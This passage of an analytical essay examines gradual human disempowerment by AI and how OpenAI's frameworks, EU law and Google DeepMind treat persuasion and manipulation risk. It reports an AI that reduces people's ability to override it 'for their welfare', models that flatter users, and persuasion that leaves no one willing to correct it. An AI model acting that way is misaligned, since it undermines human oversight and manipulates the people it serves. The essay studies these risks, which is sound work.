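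*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system could also cause a gradual loss of human influence, without competition or a harmful final goal, because a system that must look after people's welfare can rationally choose to reduce their ability to override it. The paper compares the result to the gentle despotism that Alexis de Tocqueville described, which keeps people "in perpetual childhood". Control methods have more to offer here, because a monitor could look for actions that make it harder for people to overrule the system.

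### Whether small harms add up

An institution may absorb many small losses with no visible effect until it fails, so diffuse harm is not always a simple sum of those losses. Suppose an institution has a reserve of staff skill and public trust that we score at 100. Each decision that bypasses people uses up 0.1, and the institution fails when the reserve reaches 50. It would then fail at the 500th such decision, with no visible damage before that.

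Let V be the value lost when it fails. Christiano's formula assumes that the system acts well after each decision. If that means using up no more of the reserve, the 500th decision causes the entire loss of V, much as the tenth rejection did all the harm in the hiring example. The most value one decision can lose, ρ, must therefore be at least V. The setting is not low-stakes by Christiano's formal definition, even though every act is small.

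If acting well instead means only doing what users ask, an aligned system would have made the same 500 decisions. The formula then gives a shortfall of zero, even though the institution still fails.

In practice, nobody would know where the threshold was. Suppose overseers believe the fatal decision is equally likely to be any from the 401st to the 600th. At first, each of these 200 decisions carries an expected loss of 0.5% of V. This estimate changes as the institution survives more decisions, and it also depends on whether the overseers are sure a threshold exists.

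| Decision | Chance that it is fatal, if a threshold certainly exists | The same, if there is an even chance that none exists |
|---|---|---|
| 401st | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 501st | 1% | 0.33% |
| 591st | 10% | 0.48% |
| 600th | 100% | 0.50% |

These figures assume that the institution has survived every earlier decision. Someone certain that there is a threshold should grow more worried with each uneventful decision, while someone who has doubts can reasonably take the same decisions as evidence that there is none. Two people could therefore watch the same institution for years and disagree more over time without either making a mistake.

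Even the doubter can't call the setting low-stakes if correction is slow. If it takes 100 decisions to notice a problem and change course, the possible damage in that time, ρk, is 100 times 0.5% of V, or half of everything the institution is worth. The overseers' uncertainty also spreads the loss across decisions only in their estimates. In fact, a single decision will still be the fatal one. Christiano's utility term includes such later effects, but he concedes that nobody can really compute it, because feedback on some decisions takes years.

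A triggering event of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would make the failure happen sooner. A shock that removes 30 points would reduce a full reserve of 100 to 70. After 200 decisions have lowered the reserve to 80, the same shock would reduce it to 50. An inquiry would probably blame the shock, because none of the 200 decisions would look like a cause.

### Evidence of a trend

People are delegating more. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, automated tools took over much of the code review. This resembles an early stage of the scenario, in which people are formally in charge but examine less and less. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Managers at this company could still have ordered their engineers to review code more carefully.

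Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort a user's judgement had become more common over time, though a change in who uses Claude, or what for, might explain the increase. They also suggest that such conversations could affect society as a whole, because people will probably have to compete with people who use AI before they have to compete with autonomous AI. These human-AI teams may win because they are faster, even if their work reflects values that the people in them don't really hold. Important economic and cultural work would then drift away from what people want. This mechanism is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues' data come from single conversations and don't show it happening.

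Other findings suggest that AI can increase people's control over their own decisions. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seems to have done this by supplying facts that people had overlooked. Institutions also still respond to people. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering model because of public ridicule.

This is evidence against the idea that people have already lost control, but only weak evidence against the scenario itself, which mainly concerns a time when AI does most work better than people. There is also no agreed measure of human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, even for military AI alone.

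### Whether honest advisers would be enough

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave some people with a great deal of power. Even if human labour becomes worthless, a small share of people will own capital and receive the income from it. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those too. Most people might lose their influence, but Davidson sees little reason to expect the heads of the leading states and AI companies to lose theirs.

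If developers have solved alignment, these leaders will also have truthful AI advisers that can warn them when they are heading for disaster. The leaders are few enough to make a deal. Davidson's rough guess, which is not based on data, is that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

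Kulveit replies that an institution's AI would serve the institution, and that the person nominally in charge may have little say. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the monarch's name, though the monarch no longer decides how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that English kings lost their power through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift. This is a good objection, but the example still shows that formal authority can last long after real power is gone.

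A warning also helps only if the people who hear it can act on it and want to. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, but governments have done less than the warnings call for. A leader might even knowingly accept a bargain that guarantees them power for life and leaves the AI in charge after they die.

Much of the disagreement is about the cost of keeping people in charge. Imagine two equally rich groups. One lets its AI do whatever makes the group's wealth grow fastest, at 10% a year, while the other keeps people in control and grows at 9%. The second group's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to about 39% after fifty years, and to 9% after 250. If control instead costs the second group a tenth of its wealth only once, its share drops to about 47% and stays there.

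Critics of the scenario expect something like the one-off cost, arguing that an aligned AI can compete as hard as any other while leaving people to decide how the proceeds are finally used. Kulveit's side expects a continuing cost, since people who want to understand a decision before it takes effect will always be slower than those who don't. The critics' argument is persuasive where the owners care only about the final proceeds, but weaker where people want a say in how their society runs in the meantime, because they then have to take part in the decisions.

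Davidson also makes the fair point that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. A patient who lets a better doctor choose the treatment hasn't necessarily lost anything. But the patient can usually change doctors, while people in this scenario might lose the ability to change who makes their decisions.

### Aligned systems in a changing society

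In a November 2026 paper, Großmann argues that alignment wouldn't be enough even if developers achieved it. Alignment is usually a property of one system, and he argues that it does not carry over from the parts to the whole. A group of aligned systems may behave badly, and even a well-behaved group may cause harm when it interacts with human institutions.

Großmann cites several recent experiments. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of AI models trained to follow the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. These groups met business goals more effectively than single models, but followed the principles less well. De Marzo and colleagues found that a tendency to conform could drive a population of AI agents towards the opposite of the position each would take by default. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned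 to begin with.

Some of his examples don't require a group of agents. Many public bodies can cope with comments, applications and legal filings only because writing them takes people time. AI can cut that time to almost nothing, so a flood of individually legitimate submissions might overwhelm an office. In another example, police send more patrols to one area, record more crime there because more officers are looking for it, and then send still more patrols because of those records.

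These examples make a good case that checking each AI system in a society can't guarantee that the society is safe. They don't show how likely serious harm is, so Großmann's prediction that such emergent risks will become "a major source of harm" needs more support. Several of the problems also have ordinary solutions. For example, a public body could charge a small fee for each filing, and police could adjust their records for the number of patrols.

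*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likewise treats current technical plans as necessary but not sufficient. A commenter on the paper objects that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, though the commenter means something more demanding. The Dutch officials could have switched off their model but didn't, which shows that corrigibility in the ordinary sense wouldn't be enough.

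### Whether institutions would adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Großmann discusses, regard AI as a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will continue to shape. Davidson expects the gradual pace to help, because people would understand the problem much better once it began, could use AI to solve it, and would all have a reason to act if everyone was losing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that many gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. It criticises one in which AI organises society without anyone challenging it, when in reality people would probably strike, vote and sue.

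Whether an institution can adapt may depend on how fast change comes. In the earlier example, suppose the institution regains 10 points of its reserve a year through training and reform. If it makes 100 decisions a year that bypass people, it regains as much as it loses and never fails. At 200 a year it fails after five years, and at 1,000 it fails in under seven months. An institution that has adapted well to slow changes could still be overwhelmed by fast ones.

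It might also lose the ability to adapt. If staff who rarely decide anything become worse at judging what needs reform, the 10 points a year in the example would shrink as the decisions accumulated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises a similar worry about armed forces, where the loss of control could be too subtle to detect before people had given up their authority.

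Both worries seem reasonable for institutions that stop exercising judgement altogether. They are less convincing where courts, newspapers and rival parties outside the institution can still exercise some judgement. In the Netherlands, such outsiders forced a correction, but it took about ten years.

### What could show the scenario to be wrong

No evidence could refute the scenario if we treat good news as the calm before a threshold and bad news as confirmation. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that accumulative risk is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring of thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs. This is a good reason to do research, but her reply doesn't identify what finding would count against her hypothesis, and she leaves open which warning signs would be reliable.

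The broad claim is easier to test in pieces. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the state, governments that come to depend less on taxing wages should start to serve their citizens worse than similar governments that don't. If those governments still serve their citizens equally well after decades, that part of the argument is probably wrong. Researchers could also record how often people overrule an AI recommendation, and whether the decision then changes. A fall in how often this happens would be ambiguous, because the recommendations may have improved. An organisation could check by secretly inserting some bad recommendations and seeing whether its staff still rejected them.

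The definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* depends on whether people could get their influence back, which suggests another test. The planning department could spend one week a year deciding a sample of applications without AI. If the staff couldn't do it, the city would know it had lost something, even though every AI output was sound, and it could retrain them while some still remembered how. But the exercise would cost money every year, and an organisation whose competitors skipped it would be tempted to skip it too.

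## Persuasion in company safety rules and European law

The rules that companies and governments use to decide which AI risks are serious can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Persuasion is a useful test of those rules because one conversation that nudges someone's opinion does little, but millions of nudges in the same direction could change an election. OpenAI treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk in 2023 and stopped doing so in April 2025. In May 2026 it listed a similar risk, harmful manipulation, in a document written to comply with new laws.

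### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for handling its models' most dangerous capabilities. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion, and divided each into four levels. It defined the levels for persuasion by comparing what a model could produce with what people can.

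| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Almost nothing, since such articles are everywhere |
| Medium | Like an op-ed in a reputable paper, or a chat with a typical person | Help for biased journalism, campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

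OpenAI reasoned mainly that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, whereas a model can produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was rated high or lower. The company admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

### The five criteria of 2025

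OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has no persuasion category. To be tracked, a capability must now create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
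4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

OpenAI tracks three capabilities under these rules: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second list, Research Categories, covers capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons and sandbagging, but persuasion is not on either list.

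Parts of the old persuasion category remain under other categories. The 2023 version tested social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and deception as part of persuasion. The 2025 version puts social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under the undermining of safeguards. The main risk OpenAI dropped from the framework was that a model would change the public's beliefs.

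The fifth criterion is nearly the reverse of Christiano's low-stakes setting. It limits the framework to high-stakes risks, which is sensible as long as someone is actually correcting the lower-stakes problems.

### Which criterion persuasion fails

OpenAI said only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criterion they fail. The sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests that the problem was severity. The blogger thezvi reviewed the rules in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and could find only one technical reason for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

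Persuasion seems to meet the first criterion, because OpenAI itself had described a path from persuasive models to manipulated elections. It arguably also meets the fourth, which requires that the same result was not already possible at the same cost. Propaganda is old, but OpenAI originally worried that its cost would fall to almost nothing.

Severity is harder to establish, because a manipulated election may kill no one and nobody can put a convincing price on it. The harm that OpenAI feared most in 2023 therefore barely counts on the 2025 scale. Financial harm could count, since the definition doesn't require the damage to come from one event. A chatbot that persuaded 800 million users to waste $250 each would do $200 billion of damage. Persuasion could also cause deaths indirectly, for example by starting a war, but the causal path would be long and difficult to test.

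Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, objected to a high victim threshold for a different reason. She told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children, people who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments. A threshold of thousands of victims excludes grave risks to small groups. Judging a chatbot by its average conversation has the same problem when a few of its users are suicidal.

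### When people no longer want the harm reversed

The fifth criterion applies to the outcome "once realized", so a slow build-up doesn't by itself disqualify a risk. For example, an election result is felt at once even if the persuasion behind it took a year.

OpenAI seems to accept this for self-improvement. A passage from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, counts corrupted research among the paths to severe harm, even though the corrupted work might do no harm at first.

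The word "feasible" is hard to apply to persuasion. A company can always retrain a manipulative chatbot, and voters can elect a new government, but thezvi argues that persuasion could easily become impossible to stop once started, because the people who would have to stop it "would be persuaded not to". He thinks this could happen well below the old Critical level. A model at the Critical level could presumably also convince people that it was below it.

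The faster a chatbot persuades people, the sooner a remedy stops being feasible. Suppose a chatbot spreads a harmful belief, 70% of the public want it corrected, and a correction needs majority support. If the chatbot wins over 2% of the remaining supporters each month, support falls below half in the 17th month. At 1% a month, it falls below half in the 34th. A regulator that needs two years to act would be in time only in the second case. The example is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody changes their mind back, although journalists and political opponents would be arguing the other side.

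A change isn't an irremediable harm just because people don't want to reverse it, though. If that were enough, every successful argument would do irremediable harm. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory probably doesn't want to believe it again, and most of us would call that an improvement.

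A better test would be whether people still accepted their new belief after learning how the AI had persuaded them and hearing the best counterargument. If they would change their minds but never get the chance to hear these things, the harm is real, and it is irremediable until someone can give them that chance. A slow harm becomes much harder to reverse if persuasion also wins over or discredits the kind of outsiders who forced a correction in the Dutch benefits affair.

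On this reading, some persuasion risks could meet the fifth criterion. The path is speculative, and nothing like it has been shown to happen with a real chatbot. But OpenAI's Critical level of 2023 also described a future model, and OpenAI thought such a model was worth watching for.

### The case for a high bar

OpenAI set a high bar for tracking a capability so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is a reasonable aim, because tracking a capability brings heavy duties. If a model reaches the Critical level in any tracked category, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that had to halt development because of a vague or disputed measurement would be tempted to reinterpret the measurement, and might then do the same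 with measurements of biological weapons risk.

Harmful persuasion is also harder to separate from legitimate uses. A model that explains vaccines well to a nervous parent may be good at frightening the same parent. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously called the category more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or cyberattacks. He said the risk is difficult to evaluate before release, and that dealing with malicious persuasion through terms of service seemed reasonable. Whether a message belongs to an influence operation often depends on who sends it and to how many people, which a test of the model alone can't show.

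OpenAI still addresses persuasion in three other ways, which it describes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and it investigates misuse, including influence operations. These measures suit a harm that people can correct after release.

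They also assume a manipulator, such as a campaign or a foreign government. In April 2025, nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began to roll out a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI's own training caused the flattery. No customer was breaking the terms of service, so an investigation into misuse would have found nobody to ban.

OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. As examples, it cites its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets technical standards for recording where digital media came from, and its support for state laws in Florida and California on the origin of AI content. Such records could help someone who is looking at a fake photograph, but they do little for someone who already knows they are talking to an AI. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, even an explicit warning about flattery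 did not reliably reduce its influence.

Society can also respond through schools, newspapers and election law. thezvi agrees that many aspects of persuasion need this kind of response, but doesn't think any such response could cope with a model at the old Critical level. Leaving the problem to society also makes it less clear who has to act. OpenAI can see the conversations, while electoral authorities and journalists can at best see the results.

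The case for a high bar is strong for persuasion at the Medium level, which is roughly what a typical person can do. It is weaker for the High and Critical levels, and it doesn't explain why persuasion isn't a Research Category. OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and adding a capability commits the company to little more than developing tests and threat models. Someone who agrees with OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion could still reasonably want it to be a Research Category.

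Another critic, Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the company's openness but said it would be troubling if risks lost priority just as models were getting closer to them. The available documents don't establish OpenAI's motives, but Bogen's concern applies whatever they were, because a company that can redefine its risks at any time can remove one for good or bad reasons.

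### How well experiments can measure persuasion

Recent experiments make it harder to argue that persuasion should be excluded because nobody can measure it, though that would be reason enough if it were true. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is better evidence than a questionnaire answer because it costs the person money.

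These results suggest that AI has passed the Medium level of 2023, since debate champions and professional canvassers are presumably more persuasive than a typical person. They can't show whether it has reached the High level, because a "country-wide change agent" works through crowds, allies and the press over months or years, and no experiment on individuals reproduces that. A ratio also doesn't show how large the effect is, since three times a small effect may still be small.

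The second criterion asks for more than a measurement of persuasive skill. The test must closely track the potential for severe harm, and this is where diffuse influence causes trouble. Imagine an election in which one side leads by 50.5% to 49.5%, so that the lead disappears if 0.5% of voters switch. There are two ways a chatbot could achieve this:

- One voter in ten discusses the election with it, and it changes the vote of one in twenty of them.
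- Every voter uses it, and it changes the vote of one in two hundred.

A chatbot that shifts support for a candidate by five percentage points among its users changes as many votes as one that shifts it by half a point among ten times as many users. A developer could look for either effect by randomly assigning people to talk to the chatbot or not, then comparing the share in each group who support the favoured candidate. With an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate (two-sided), the test needs about 1,600 people per group to find the five-point shift and about 157,000 per group to find the half-point shift.

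Tests before release can detect strong persuasion in a few conversations much more easily than weak persuasion in nearly all of them. A company with hundreds of millions of users could in principle collect the larger sample needed to detect weak persuasion after release. But it would be experimenting on voters in a real election, would have to trust what they said about their votes, and would find the influence only after many people had been exposed to it.

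Greenblatt gave diffuse influence a low priority partly because he expected basic checks to limit how much of it could get past them. That may be right, but these sample sizes suggest that an effect large enough to matter in a close election could go undetected in a test with a few thousand participants.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI (2026) published an additional set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, mainly to meet legal requirements. It serves as the safety document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and as a public summary of the one required by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's main guide to the most serious risks.

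The new document covers four systemic risks. Three resemble the risks OpenAI already tracks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI describes as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public or undermine democracy.

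The bar for severe harm is far lower than in the Preparedness Framework. It includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in "a single incident". If a chatbot's bad answers contributed to a hundred deaths in a hundred separate conversations, each incident would involve only one death. The Dutch benefits affair cost more than $1 billion in compensation, but it consisted of many thousands of separate decisions. OpenAI could still count harm that accumulates, because the figures are examples of severe harm and not its full definition, but it gives no number for when it would.

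OpenAI has written three tiers of capability for the other three risks, and it checks which tier a model has reached before releasing it. It has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory because the area is so new, and it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The debate over the 2025 framework showed that there are decent arguments for that belief. Novelty is a weaker reason for having no tiers, because OpenAI published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and has written tiers for loss of control even though those are also mostly exploratory.

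OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it decides what is acceptable partly by reviewing the tiers for each risk. It has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI could still hold a model back over manipulation, but outsiders can't tell what result would be bad enough.

OpenAI's schedule for updating its safety reports also works better for sudden changes than for slow ones. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the report on each of its most capable models in the EU. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, even if the model's influence on users has accumulated. A serious incident, or a new use that makes the model riskier, could prompt an update at any time, but gradual influence may involve neither.

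### What the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk much more broadly than OpenAI does. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to be sudden or irreversible, so in principle it covers slow and widely spread harm.

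Developers of these models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Social harms could fall outside these rules mainly because a systemic risk must be specific to highly capable models. Weak models can flatter people too, so a developer could argue that flattery is an ordinary fault rather than a systemic risk. The counterargument is that a more capable model flatters more convincingly and has more users.

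A separate part of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, which is the clearest recognition of diffuse harm in any of the rules discussed here. However, the word "purposefully" in the ban may exclude a chatbot that learned to manipulate by accident.

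The code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary. When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament worried that the latest draft of the code had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, according to Goldman and Kahn. The final version, published that July, requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. That probably explains why manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in a legal framework rather than in the Preparedness Framework.

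The code's description of manipulation is also wider than OpenAI's. It covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and includes personalised persuasion that runs over many turns of conversation and that people can't reasonably detect. The code treats speed and difficulty of reversal as factors that can help make a risk systemic, whereas OpenAI's 2025 criteria require one or the other. Both descriptions still refer to "strategic" distortion, which fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot biased by its training data.

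Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI in one respect by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company must then show that its safeguards are adequate before making the model generally available. Influence that builds up over many conversations could count, but a slight slant in answers to everyday questions probably would not.

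| Rule | Is slow or widely spread harm covered? | What the developer must do about persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Yes, if the model is persuasive enough | Not release a model above Medium risk |
| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Only if it ends in severe harm that is immediate or irremediable | Nothing under this framework |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Partly, but its figures are for single incidents | Assess the risk, with no stated threshold |
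| EU AI Act | Yes, if specific to highly capable models | Assess and reduce the risk |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the distortion is strategic | Assess the risk and decide whether it is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, in high-stakes contexts and on a severe scale | Show that safeguards are adequate before general release |

A broad definition doesn't guarantee better protection. The AI Act covers the most, but it leaves developers to decide how to measure harm to "society as a whole", and they can disagree in good faith for years. Google DeepMind's threshold covers less, but a test could show that a model had crossed it. The 2023 Preparedness Framework had both a wide scope and a clear consequence, though its upper levels would have been very hard to test.

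### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that outside organisations would help, and that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI's announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention persuasion.

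The new version does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. The GPT-6.2 system card, published on 17 November, still uses the 2025 framework's three categories. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, describes new requirements such as safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. These could reveal that a model manipulates people, if somebody looks for manipulation.

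OpenAI has meanwhile rewritten the Model Spec, one of the places it moved persuasion to. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the 29 October version is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency, and says models should help users make their own decisions. A model that followed it would be much less likely to manipulate anyone, whether or not a person was using it to manipulate, so it addresses a gap in usage rules. But OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the new text. After the flattery episode, it promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, but it has not published how manipulative a model would have to be for that to happen.
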